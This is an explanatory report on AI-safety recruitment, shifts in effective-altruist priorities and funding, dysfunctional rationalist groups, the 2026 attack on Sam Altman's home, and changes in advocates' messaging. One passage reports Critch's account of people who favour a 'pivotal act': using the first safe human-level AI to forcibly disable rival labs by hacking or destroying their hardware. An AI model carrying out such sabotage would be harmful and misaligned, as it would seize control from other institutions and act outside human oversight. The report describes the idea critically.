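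34th Street Magazine's April 2026 report describes students who attended fellowships. In 2022 the Atlas Fellowship chose 100 teenagers from over 4,000 applicants and offered scholarships of up to $50,000. One of those chosen spent 12 days at its summer camp in Berkeley, heard alignment researchers describe their work, and came away convinced that the problem was serious. He now does AI safety research at Penn and also works for a nonprofit that helps Ukrainian refugees reach safety. Another student said the worksheets at a different fellowship "indoctrinate you into an ideology", then went back as an instructor and tried to persuade others.

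Hazem Hassan, who revived Penn's effective altruism club, had planned to start companies, give his income to effective causes and perhaps enter politics. Worry about AI made him consider working on its safety instead. He had already given up a service that advised local students on applying to college, because he decided it merely helped some applicants at the expense of others. That decision came from the movement's older habit of asking whether a good deed does any good overall, not from worry about AI.

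Hassan cites a forecast that puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at about one in 13, and asks whether it would be worth improving the odds to one in 13.1. It obviously would, but if one person could do that, 131 people could remove the risk entirely, and AE Studio's survey alone reached almost that many alignment researchers. Hassan may have meant the number only as an illustration. Taken literally, it is an example of how someone can greatly overestimate their own effect without vanity, just by choosing a number that looks small.

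Clubs have a practical reason to push AI careers. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* sets out the "multiplier effect" argument that persuading an equally talented friend to spend a career on the problem nearly doubles one's own lifetime impact. AI safety needs skilled people, whereas a malaria charity mostly needs money for nets and so gains more from donors than from extra staff. A club that asks where its members' labour would do the most good will therefore often direct them to AI safety, even if they care just as much about malaria.

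Career advice has also shifted toward AI. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on using their careers to do good, was once best known for suggesting that they take well-paid jobs and give much of the money away. In 2025 it announced that it would focus on AI. Its *Building the field of AI safety* recommends recruiting and training others as a career in itself, because an hour of this work can enable many hours of research.

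This approach also drives people away. A former co-president of the effective altruism club at the University of Toronto quit because she disliked "how instrumental" she felt. A young woman at the Atlas camp cut back her contact with the movement after several men there challenged her feminism, and she now leads advocacy for minority students. She did so because of how those men treated her, and describing AI risk differently wouldn't have changed that. The magazine interviewed only a handful of people, and its reporters were more likely to find people with strong views than those who came to one event and never returned.

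The extinction framing may also exclude researchers who already work on making AI safe. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh make this argument in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), which reviews 383 papers that state a clear need for safe AI. They found the papers mainly by searching academic databases in November 2023. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabeled training examples that make a system perform badly. Others dealt with deliberate attacks on AI systems, or with robots and software agents that learn by trying actions that might be dangerous.

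The review shows that much safety research deals with the failures of current systems. It can't show that the framing excluded anyone, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh read papers and did not interview their writers. A specialist in mislabelled data might have found the talk of extinction off-putting, or might never have heard of the AI safety community. The review also leaves out the web forums and most of the unreviewed papers in which people worried about extinction publish their work, so it can't measure what share of the field they make up. Researchers could test the argument directly by asking the people who wrote those 383 papers whether they had considered joining the community, and why they hadn't.

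### Have members changed causes?

In the movement's 2015 survey, global health and poverty was clearly its members' top cause. By 2024, members gave AI risks about equal priority, with about 70% of respondents rating each cause a top or near-top priority.

Pedersen and Moss also asked how the movement should divide its resources. The answers varied with how engaged people felt they were.

| Share of resources members would give | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
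| --- | --- | --- |
| Longtermist causes, including global catastrophic risks | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| Near-term causes that help people | 29.6% | 45.8% |

This pattern is what one would expect if the movement recruited people through their concern about poverty and then moved them on to AI, as Techdirt alleges. But people who already care about AI may also become more engaged because the movement has more jobs for them, and people who care about poverty may leave. About 40% fewer people answered the 2024 survey than the 2022 one. If supporters of global health were more likely to stop answering, AI would have risen in the rankings without anyone changing their mind. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* found a similar pattern five years earlier and warned against inferring too strong a link between involvement and causes. Following the same members from year to year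 would show how many changed their minds and how many left.

By contrast, the effective altruists in AE Studio's survey found global health and animal welfare more promising than AI, though they expected the community to put AI first. Only about a quarter agreed that the movement's shift towards longtermism had been good. Rethink Priorities replied to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* that the finding on causes was overstated, because respondents in its own larger samples put AI nearly level with poverty, and highly engaged members favoured longtermist causes. Part of the gap probably arose because AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers separately, which removed many of the people keenest on AI from its sample of effective altruists.

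Belief in longtermism, the view that the very long-term future matters most, fell slightly between 2022 and 2024 even as AI gained support as a cause. Members of the movement remained divided over longtermism. Some who reject it have stayed, and for some of them the fear of dying from AI soon is enough reason to work on AI safety.

### Shares of funding and amounts of money

AI's growing share of the movement's money is easier to document. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) roughly estimates that 30% of the money moved in 2025 went to reducing global catastrophic risks, up from 20% in 2024. About half went to global health.

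However, a cause can receive a smaller share of a funder's spending without receiving less money. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is an example. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, up more than 50% from 2024. Its spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million to $157 million. The table uses exactly $1 billion for the 2025 total and exactly 50% for the increase, which puts the 2024 total at $667 million.

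| Coefficient Giving's spending | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical AI safety | $46 million | $157 million |
| Everything else | $621 million | $843 million |
| Technical AI safety's share of the total | 7% | 16% |

The share going to everything else fell from 93% of the total to 84%, but the amount rose by about $220 million. That category includes other work on AI and pandemic preparedness, so the table doesn't show how much went to the poor. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) puts its 2025 grants for people and farm animals at over $400 million.

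Critics can still argue that nearer causes lost money they would otherwise have received. If technical AI safety had stayed at 7% of the larger budget, it would have received about $69 million in 2025, leaving $88 million for other work. At GiveWell's figure of $5,500 a life, that could have paid for enough malaria nets to save 16,000 people. This assumes that donors would have given just as much and that net programmes could have used the money. Growth makes budget trade-offs less painful, but the funder acknowledges that it still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions" between its funds.

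Earlier figures give less support to the idea that AI took money from the poor. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) originally reported that AI and other longtermist causes were crowding out funding for global health. Its author withdrew some of the conclusions after readers pointed out missing grants. The revised data show GiveWell's funding holding steady in 2025 while total EA funding grew. A commenter calculated that funding fell by 9% for global health and 13% for longtermist causes between 2022 and 2024, after FTX collapsed. Another commenter replied that global health had lost more in dollars and that Open Philanthropy was sending far less to GiveWell.

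That last decline seems to have partly reversed. Coefficient Giving has renewed its support and expects to direct a little over 10% of its 2026 giving to GiveWell's recommendations. GiveWell says this will greatly increase what it can grant in the near term. In its review of 2025, GiveWell (2026) also reports that it is funding a growing number and range of programmes.

Some of the money for AI safety would probably not have gone to global health anyway. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025, with 86% going to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The fund largely aims to reduce global catastrophic risks, so its AI grants are most likely to displace projects on pandemics or nuclear war. Global health also suffered a far larger loss, unrelated to AI, when the United States cut billions of dollars in foreign aid in 2025. GiveWell's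 *Metrics Report 2025* lists 25 grants, worth $53 million, to meet urgent needs that those cuts created.

### What recruits would have done otherwise

Defenders say that many people who join AI safety would otherwise have worked in industry, not for a local charity. The field's training programmes support this claim. In 2019 Coefficient Giving made its first grant to the programme now called MATS, then a student side project meant to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field. Coefficient Giving also competes for staff with AI companies, where some of its candidates could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work.

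But candidates choosing between a foundation and an AI company have already decided to work on AI safety, so their options don't show what they would have done if they had never heard the warning. Some might have given away part of a high salary. A programmer who earns $200,000 and gives a tenth of it to malaria charities saves three or four lives a year, at GiveWell's estimated cost per life. If that programmer moves to a poorly paid research job and stops giving, the charities lose $20,000 a year without losing any employees. Hassan's original plan to earn and donate would have had the same cost, or a larger one if his companies had done well.

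Some recruits do come directly from nearer causes. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* was moving into the field after more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government. Several people had told the commenter that former government employees were too rigid for AI work. The field can therefore attract people from public health and then discourage them from staying.

MATS could provide much better evidence. It admits only 4–7% of applicants, so many of those it rejects must be nearly as qualified as those it accepts. If most of those who narrowly missed a place went to work for technology companies, the defence would be largely right about careers. If many returned to medicine, teaching or aid work, the critics would have an example of people whom the field draws away from nearer causes. A study would also have to ask accepted and rejected applicants about their donations,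 and allow for rejected applicants who found another way into AI safety.

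## Case reports of overwork, closed groups and violence

Programmes such as MATS reject most applicants. Someone who believes that AI will soon kill everyone, and who can't get a job preventing it, still has to decide what to do with that belief. *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Brennan, Asterisk, August 2025) describes people for whom this went badly.

Brennan interviewed ten people who had been associated with small groups in or near the rationalist community. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included Brennan's exes, former clients and the father of their child's best friend. These ties got Brennan franker answers than most reporters would get, but also gave Brennan reasons to think well of the community. Brennan calls the community "remarkably functional" overall, but counts "perhaps half a dozen" small groups with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless.

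### How high stakes can lead into a closed group

Brennan's proposed path starts with the beliefs that AI as capable as people will arrive very soon and that it will kill everyone unless somebody makes a heroic effort to stop it. Anyone who holds both beliefs may find it hard to see the point of becoming a nurse or a novelist, but many of these people lack the skills for AI research or policy. Brennan thinks Yudkowsky's essays especially appeal to people with serious problems to solve, such as mental illness, trauma or a lack of affordable housing, and those problems make it even harder for them to contribute.

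People who feel guilty that they aren't helping attach themselves to any project that might help. Some are repeatedly rejected or move from one small grant to the next. Others fare worse and join a group that promises them a role. If depression or procrastination is all that keeps a person from helping to prevent extinction, curing it seems worth almost any effort, so the group spends its days discussing its members' psychological problems. Eventually everything that happens in the group's house seems to matter to the future of the world. An interviewee who knew one of the groups said this makes small things seem very big, and also makes big things seem about the same size as small ones. A gunfight with the police can then feel no more serious than an argument about the dishes.

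According to Brennan, many people join because they feel useless, and the group then makes them feel like "some of the most important people who had ever lived". This differs from the usual picture of a messiah complex. If Brennan is right, a personality test given to newcomers would not detect grandiosity, because they would not have developed it yet.

Brennan says that members of two groups, Leverage Research and the Zizians, felt this way. The philosopher Geoff Anders founded Leverage, a research organisation, in 2011 and later moved it to the San Francisco Bay Area. AI was only one of its concerns. Laurenson's *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* reports that recruits could also work on ending ageing or factory farming. It also reports that Anders told a funder the main obstacle to solving the world's worst problems was a lack of insight into human behaviour. Almost everyone therefore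 spent hours examining their own mind.

Some of Leverage's researchers came to believe that harmful mental processes, which they called "demons", could pass from one person to another. The term began as a metaphor, but over time many of them came to think the occult was a real way to influence the subconscious. By Brennan's account, even deciding whose turn it was to fetch the groceries meant working around somebody's paranormal beliefs, and factions fought each other with rituals. In 2019 Anders restructured most of the organisation and nearly all the staff left. Leverage is a good example of how a world-saving mission can affect a group, though not of the effects of fear of AI in particular.

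The Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists linked to six violent deaths, are harder to explain. The group has no former members to interview, and Brennan calls anything written about its internal life "inherently speculative". Brennan blames an obscure version of decision theory (the study of rational choice) under which members should always escalate when threatened. One man accused of murdering a witness seems to have had little contact with the group's leader beyond reading her blog, so pressure from housemates can't be the whole explanation. Abrams writes that the leader embraced violence to stop AI, but the violence Brennan describes involved a landlord and the police, not AI developers.

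Benton House, the first rationalist group house, turned out much better. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he entered the community. In the mornings he told himself that "the lightcone", rationalist jargon for the whole future of the observable universe, depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. This belief was as grand as any at Leverage, but it seems to have done him good. He became less depressed, and now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health charities. He doesn't recommend living this way permanently, because "you burn out on it eventually".

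Brennan asked people what an ordinary day in their group had been like. People from Benton House and similar groups remembered learning to drive, getting a first programming job, and scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok. One person from the dysfunctional groups remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip showed that someone intended to let down their comrades. Brennan concludes that groups stay healthy when they do things that can visibly succeed or fail, and go wrong when they mostly discuss psychology and each other.

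The best evidence for this comes from inside Leverage, where everyone had the same founder and mission. Teams with a practical goal, such as the one that launched a cryptocurrency, tended to function better than teams that spent their days on introspection. This could be partly because troubled people chose the introspective teams, but not everyone who did that work had chosen it at the outset. Laurenson describes a physicist, James Dama, who moved across the country to join Leverage's startup incubator and went to work full-time on psychology after the incubator fell apart.

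### Other causes, and what Brennan advises

Blume's case shows that someone can believe the future depends on them without it ruining their life. Groups can also go wrong without this belief, since Brennan notes that many Bay Area groups outside the rationalist community become obsessed with the inner workings of the mind too. At most, the belief makes trouble more likely when there are already other problems, several of which Brennan names.

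Isolation is the most obvious factor. Leverage's researchers lived together, mostly dated and socialised within the group, and got their meals, transport and sometimes their therapy from their employer. Teams kept their research secret from one another, so the saner teams couldn't act as a check on the rest. Outsiders unintentionally made the isolation worse. Members who had to defend Leverage at every party stopped going to parties and lost touch with the people most likely to tell them something was wrong.

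Members without money, work or a family to return to also had more to lose by leaving. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many people from such groups, told Brennan that one person can do well in an organisation that harms another, and that a major difference is whether each feels secure enough to push back or leave.

Several interviewees also blamed consequentialism, the view that an action is right if it has the best results. At Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, the leader persuaded some followers that he would achieve extraordinary things once he was no longer depressed. Spending any amount of time, money and emotional energy on curing him therefore seemed justified. The case for preventing extinction has the same form, since the benefit is large enough to outweigh any personal sacrifice. The difference is that the followers could have checked whether their leader had ever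 achieved anything extraordinary.

Ten interviews can't separate these causes, especially since most of the troubled groups had several at once. Brennan also knew before the interviews which groups had turned out badly, and people who have left a bad group probably remember the ten-hour arguments better than ordinary daily life. Even so, Brennan's advice is sensible, and following it would do little harm if the theory is wrong.

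Brennan advises people considering such a group to be wary if it mostly discusses psychology, and much warier if the talks last for hours, centre on the members' own feelings and aren't any fun. Brennan says they should do some work whose success an outsider could judge, keep friends outside the group (including several who aren't rationalists), and get their job, housing and therapy from different places. When everyone around them agrees on something, they should check the argument themselves or ask someone they didn't meet through the group. They should be especially suspicious of long, abstract arguments that it is fine to hurt people or that one thing matters so much that nothing else does. Brennan also says people with nowhere else to go should be cautious about joining at all.

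The warning about long arguments is awkward for AI safety, because the case for putting extinction first can easily become an argument that nothing else matters. Brennan doesn't tell people to reject that case, and credits rationalists with being among the first to warn about AI. People can accept that AI is the most important problem in the world and still limit their working hours.

### Accounts of overwork and breakdown

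In 2021, Zoe Curzi, a former researcher at Leverage, made the first detailed public complaint about life there. She wrote in an essay that for months she had prayed for hours most nights to rid herself of "demons" she felt she had picked up from colleagues. She also reported symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

Laurenson's history, which professional fact-checkers reviewed, makes the complaint easy to believe. In 2016 the organisation warned recruits in its handbook that its psychological techniques appeared to cause effects including shaking, severe depression and paranoia. Dama, a close friend of Laurenson's, sometimes heard screams and hysterical crying through the building's walls, and was told this was a standard outcome of the psychology programme.

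Others remember Leverage more fondly. Emily Crotteau, who joined in 2015, called the early period "very, very idyllic". Another former employee, Cathleen, answered Curzi with her own account. She explained the demons, without denying them, by writing that anyone who seriously tries to figure out psychology is likely to discover very strange things. Both kinds of memory can be accurate, because Leverage seems to have become worse over time and people on different teams had very different experiences.

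The evidence on overwork is thinner. In the discussion of *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, someone who visited Leverage for a couple of months in 2014 recalled people "working" about 80 hours a week. The visitor put "working" in quotation marks and rated the organisation's output at about two out of ten. Long hours also don't always feel harmful. One member of Black Lotus, who had been stuck in a dead-end job for years, worked sixteen-hour days running a building crew and felt more capable than he ever had.

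Curzi's essay prompted Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, to write about her time there and around the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on reasoning. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) describes a psychotic break in October 2017, for which she was hospitalized for one to two weeks. She believed that she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed significant parts of the world, and for days she was afraid to move in case she harmed the people around her.

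Taylor had taken psychedelic drugs shortly before, but she also connects the delusion with what she had heard at work. Colleagues discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, saying that discussing the subject could make it come sooner and put the world at risk. She asks whether it is surprising that, after more than a year of hearing that a blog post might help destroy the world, she came to think she could destroy it with her mind. She also recalls noticing how other people fell short of solving the alignment problem, until solving it seemed "uniquely my job". This feeling is close to heroic responsibility, and hers is the clearest first-hand account of someone breaking down under it.

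Taylor doesn't blame ambition itself. She argues that people sometimes have to attempt very hard things, and that anyone who succeeds at them really would be special. She thinks ordinary companies also do a lot of psychological damage, and she didn't regret choosing MIRI over a job offer from Google.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied that Taylor had left out the main cause. He said that most, and perhaps all, of the people who had breakdowns had been involved with the Zizians or with a circle that regarded MIRI and CFAR as corrupt. By his account, members of that circle encouraged psychedelic drugs and discouraged people from seeking treatment for psychosis. He admitted that he lacked hard evidence for all of this.

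Many readers found him convincing. Taylor's follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, records that her post's score on LessWrong had fallen from over 200 to 61, while his comment stood at 382. But the two explanations are compatible. A person who already fears that a careless sentence could end the world may be easier to frighten, and drugs could make the fear much worse. Neither the votes nor Taylor's memory of her own crisis can show how much each contributed.

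More people came forward after Taylor, according to the Longterm Wiki, and in 2023 a Bloomberg report on abuse in the rationalist community brought the subject to a much wider audience. Sexual abuse needs a different explanation from burnout. A commenter on Curzi's essay suggested that the community attracts people who will work for little pay, donate generously and take odd ideas seriously, which makes them easier to exploit.

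### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Before dawn on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. It set fire to an outside gate but injured nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters a few miles away.

Federal prosecutors allege that he had travelled to California to kill Altman. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, says he struck the headquarters' glass doors with a chair and told people there that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Officers found him with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document whose first part was titled "Your Last Warning". The document called for the killing of AI executives and investors, and listed names and addresses.

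Henrys (2026) reports in *Man charged with attempted murder after Molotov cocktail thrown at home* that the writer promised "some more words on the matter of our impending extinction" in one section of the document. The writer also said that anyone who asks others to kill "must lead by example". In a closing letter, the writer told Altman that if he lived, he should take it as "a sign from the divine" to redeem himself. If prosecutors are right about who wrote the document, fear of extinction was part of the stated motive. The writer also expected others to follow, which is closer to claiming special importance than fear alone would be.

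Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to the state charges, which include attempted murder. His lawyer says that he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and that prosecutors have oversimplified the case. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported on July 8 that he was receiving treatment and that the judge had set a preliminary hearing for August 19. He also faces federal charges, one of which carries up to 20 years in prison.

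Police have investigated whether he acted alone. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reports that in June detectives were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout, though such a call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

The suspect had only a slight link to organised campaigning. He had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had flagged one as ambiguous and warned him. PauseAI condemned the attack in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) and said he had held no role in the group, attended none of its events and received no support from it.

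Fortune (2026) quotes a message from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." The message is chilling to read now, but before the attack it could have been an invitation to sign a petition. A moderator who banned everyone who wrote like that would ban many harmless members.

### Whether apocalyptic talk leads to violence

Some people in Silicon Valley accused AI's critics of inspiring the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Altman wrote that night that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives". He also said fear of AI was justified and asked everyone to tone down their rhetoric and tactics.

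Abrams made the argument most fully in Tech Policy Press that July, writing that people who believe the end is near will accept greater risks to prevent it and may feel that the usual moral rules no longer apply. Abrams compared apocalyptic rhetoric about AI with the Islamic State's use of apocalyptic visions to justify its brutality, and cited Theodore Kaczynski, who justified almost 20 years of bombings by claiming that modern technology had to be destroyed before it destroyed humanity. Moreno-Gama had told podcast reporters before the attack that AI would probably end the human race.

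Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is about 100 million adults, almost none of whom attack anyone. The 17% in Politico's September poll who thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity would be about 45 million people. Belief in doom is therefore a very poor predictor of whether a particular person is dangerous.

Abrams could still be right, because a warning that reaches 100 million people could lead to a death by pushing just one of them into violence. But any message with an audience that large will reach a few dangerous people. If the defence is right about the psychosis, talk about AI may have determined whom the suspect attacked without making him violent. Calmer talk might then have protected Altman and endangered someone else, but a single case isn't enough to tell.

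Advocates reply that they can't withhold a true warning just because someone may misuse it. A doctor who announces an epidemic may provoke attacks on foreigners, but people still need to know about it. Abrams grants much of this, writing that AI leaders must be open about the risks and should base what they say on facts instead of fear. That advice works well for exaggerated claims, but it is harder to apply to someone like Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, whose sincere estimate of the risk sounds apocalyptic however he states it.

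PauseAI also argues that peaceful groups prevent violence, because without them frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. A case from November 2025 gives this some support. Members of StopAI, a more confrontational group, alerted AI companies' security staff after a colleague disappeared, because they worried he might be a danger to himself or others. If he had belonged to no group, he would have had no colleagues to raise the alarm, though a critic could answer that he might also have been less desperate. PauseAI's moderators did warn the suspect in the Altman case, but the warning evidently wasn't enough.

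Some people who don't fear extinction from AI are also hostile to Altman. Transformer found that AI safety insiders were quick to condemn the attack, while many people outside the field cheered it on social media, as others had cheered the killing of a health insurance executive in 2024. It also reports that police soon arrested two more people over shots fired at Altman's house, apparently with no connection to Moreno-Gama. AI executives would still have enemies if talk of extinction stopped, because some people blame them for lost jobs or dislike them simply for being billionaires.

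Such violence also wouldn't work. OpenAI would appoint another chief executive, its rivals would carry on, and the campaign for a pause would lose much of its public support.

### How common these cases are

The cases show that belief in enormous stakes can contribute to a breakdown, and they suggest how. They don't show how often this happens, and the six deaths linked to the Zizians illustrate how much any estimate depends on the size of the community. The table assumes that the deaths are spread over ten years and that the American murder rate is about 6 per 100,000 people a year. Its last column uses an invented rate of 1 per 100,000 for people who rarely commit murder, such as university graduates with steady jobs.

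| Who counts as part of the community | Assumed size | Deaths per 100,000 a year | Compared with all Americans | Compared with a low-crime group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The social core in the Bay Area | 800 | 75 | 12.5 times as high | 75 times as high |
| Everyone who goes to meetups | 5,000 | 12 | Twice as high | 12 times as high |
| Regular readers of the forums and blogs | 50,000 | 1.2 | One-fifth as high | About the same |

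The sizes are guesses, although a participant in the discussion of Curzi's essay put the community at "many hundreds". A critic can cite the top row and a defender the bottom one, and both will have done the arithmetic correctly. The top right figure is 375 times the lowest one in the comparison with all Americans, solely because the two figures use different definitions of a rationalist and different comparison groups.

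Even a reliable headcount wouldn't settle much. All six deaths are linked to one small group, so they are closer to one event than six. If that group had never formed, every figure in the table would be zero. People also started counting deaths among rationalists because they had heard about the Zizians, which guarantees a high number. A fair comparison would require picking several communities in advance, such as start-ups, strict churches and activist groups, and counting the deaths in all of them.

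The number of breakdowns also has to be judged against the size of the group. Taylor knew of at least three people besides herself who went into psychiatric hospital from the circle around MIRI and CFAR. If one adult in 200 is admitted in a given year, a circle of 270 people would have about four admissions over three years, while a circle of 60 would have fewer than one. Taylor didn't say how many people she counted as part of the circle.

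One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, just "more interestingly dysfunctional". Abuse, bad workplaces and murder happen everywhere, but journalists are far more likely to write about them if they involve demons and decision theory. This is probably true of press coverage, and it is a good reason not to judge the community by its most famous cases, but it can't show that these harms are equally common among rationalists and other people. Some harm in closed groups never becomes public, and Taylor thought that many people around both organisations had symptoms nobody else knew about.

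## How advocates have changed what they say

Brennan's advice is for individuals who fear that AI will kill everyone. Advocates have also argued over what to tell the public, and since about 2021 several prominent ones have deliberately changed their wording, their tone or what they ask people to do.

### Dropping longtermism

In early 2022, longtermism was becoming the public face of effective altruism. FTX had a Future Fund for improving humanity's long-term prospects, and William MacAskill was about to publish *What We Owe the Future*, a book arguing for longtermism. That April, Alexander (2022) questioned in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* whether the word “longtermism” was helpful.

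Scott Alexander cited a report that gave a 10% chance of AI transforming the world by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. He argued that, on those figures, AI might kill anyone under about 50 and everyone they know. Yet advocates often began by asking people to care about their descendants in the year 30,000. He thought philosophers should say what really motivates them, but that other people would respond better to hearing about a danger to themselves.

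Alexander also thought longtermism rarely changed what anyone did. For a case where it would, he imagined a choice between rescuing a billion people from poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, someone who counts only the living should be indifferent, while a longtermist should prefer the chance to prevent the war. He pointed out that, in practice, nobody can rescue a billion people for certain.

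MacAskill replied that in early message tests by Rethink Priorities, people had responded about equally well to longtermism and existential risk, and that many people online dismissed AI risk as doomsday cultism. Another commenter answered that two of the three best messages in those tests were mainly about risk. MacAskill's better argument was that advocates should promote their goals instead of the means. People who hear that eating less meat is good for their health may replace beef with chicken, which is worse for animals. Similarly, people who are told only that AI might kill them may later hear that it could make them immortal, and decide to speed up its development.

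An appeal to self-interest also works only if the risk is high. One commenter noted that a longtermist would still give AI priority if the chance of catastrophe over the next 30 years were one in a thousand. That is about a third of an American's risk of dying in a car accident over the same period, by Shulman and Thornley's figures, and few people reorganise their lives to avoid car accidents.

Another commenter thought Torres was "basically right" that longtermism has messianic tendencies. The commenter argued that someone who simply adds up welfare would choose a 99% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of a glorious future across the stars over five billion safe years on Earth. Alexander's proposal doesn't address this worry, because it changes what advocates say to outsiders but not what they believe.

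In *EA and Longtermism* (2023), Claire Zabel made a similar case from a more influential position, as leader of the Open Philanthropy team that funded recruitment into longtermist work. Writing in a personal capacity, Zabel suspected that the field was losing good people who found effective altruism too philosophical or too utilitarian. Zabel argued that if advocates woke up with no memory of their movement and learned that AI might soon kill everyone, they would be unlikely to start recruiting with a theory about the distant future.

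Zabel also found it "a bit dicey" to introduce people to effective altruism while expecting them to end up working on something more specific. This concern, from a funder of the recruiting, is close to Techdirt's charge of bait-and-switch. But Zabel acknowledged that a surprisingly large share of people doing valuable work on existential risk had arrived through effective altruism, and in 2022 knew of relatively few who had come because of the risk alone.

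The proposed replacement keeps much of the "save the world" framing. In Zabel's version, a small group is doing reckless things with technology and it is "good and noble" to try to stop the disaster. Zabel cites the popularity of stories about saving the world as evidence that the message fits ordinary morality. Longtermists at least have to compare AI with other causes. One reader, Jelle Donders, feared that recruits who heard only about extinction would stop making such comparisons and become "more culty/dogmatic".

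Readers also disagreed about honesty. One thought it dishonest to recruit people with arguments that the recruiter doesn't find the most compelling. Another said that "you and everyone you love may die" is a misleading pitch for a movement that often ignores disasters that would kill only 90% of people. But a reader called Vanessa, who works on AI safety and is not a longtermist, gives this reason for doing the work. The pitch is honest from someone like that, but more doubtful from someone who would lose interest in the danger if it threatened only people alive today.

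By November 2023, organisations had also changed some of the names they used. Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, noted among other examples that Open Philanthropy's longtermist community team had become "GCR (global catastrophic risk) Capacity Building" and the Longtermism Fund had become the Emerging Challenges Fund. Barnes guessed that nearly all of this was public relations, and found it somewhat deceptive if the organisations' real motives had stayed the same. Zabel replied that it was mostly not about public relations, and said the first draft of the 2023 post dated from the summer of 2022. A researcher at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate, said its new label was meant to include donors who cared about catastrophes for different reasons.

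David Moss of Rethink Priorities, who joined the same discussion, knew of no study that directly tested whether the new wording worked better. Longtermism rated poorly in his organisation's later pilots, which supports the decision to stop leading with it. But so few Americans had heard the word that renaming a few funds can't have changed many minds among the public. Any effect would be on students, donors and officials, and nobody appears to have measured it.

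### Speaking less like a saviour

In 2012 Karnofsky complained that the Singularity Institute offered no good evidence of special ability. When he finished his own series of essays on AI in 2021, he was careful not to claim any. In *Call to Vigilance*, he put the chance of transformative AI this century at about two in three, but wrote that he felt "underqualified and ignorant about what to do next". He therefore declined to end with a call to action, and asked readers to do whatever was clearly helpful now and otherwise to learn, meet others who were interested, and be ready to act later.

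This is almost the opposite of heroic responsibility, because it lets people admit that they don't yet know how to help. It makes the speaker less important but keeps the stakes high, since Karnofsky still described the coming decades as possibly the most important in history. *The Wild and Wacky Claims of Karnofsky's Most Important Century* criticises the series as vague, lacking in rigour and often sensationalist, and modesty about the speaker's role will not win over readers who object to the size of the claim.

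Modest language also can't help a group whose actual plan is alarming. Andrew Critch (2022) reported in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that he had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought the first company to build safe, human-level AI should use it to shut down all its rivals by force, for example by hacking into their computers or sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware. These people reasoned that a careless company would eventually build an AI that killed everyone, so a careful company had to stop it first. Others joked about melting the world's chip factories, and Critch warned that outsiders might not realise they were joking.

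Critch agreed about the danger but thought the conclusion didn't follow. He argued that a company could show neutral outsiders what its weaker systems could do before it had such a powerful one, and those outsiders could help bring in regulation. In the meantime, merely intending to use force would do harm. Other institutions would refuse to cooperate, employees would distrust colleagues who had doubts, and rivals who heard of the plan would race harder and fear for their own safety. Critch wanted humanity to have emergency means of disabling dangerous AI hardware, but thought AI companies shouldn't be the ones to prepare them.

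Critch gave no examples to support these predictions, but they are believable. People would distrust a company that planned to sabotage its competitors, however politely it spoke. One reply was that people favour such plans because they have given up on persuading governments, and that telling them "this is the UN's job" is useless if the UN doesn't care. In a follow-up that June, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch accepted that involving many people and institutions takes more coordination, but thought it might still be more practical and less risky than a single act. Pessimism about governments was more justified in 2022 than it is now, since by September 2026 a US senator was promising a bill to ban superintelligence.

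Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the best-known warning against prophetic talk in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He said he was often put off by public figures, including the leaders of AI companies, who promised a wonderful future with AI "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He also thought that talk of uploaded minds and space travel made people take claims about AI less seriously.

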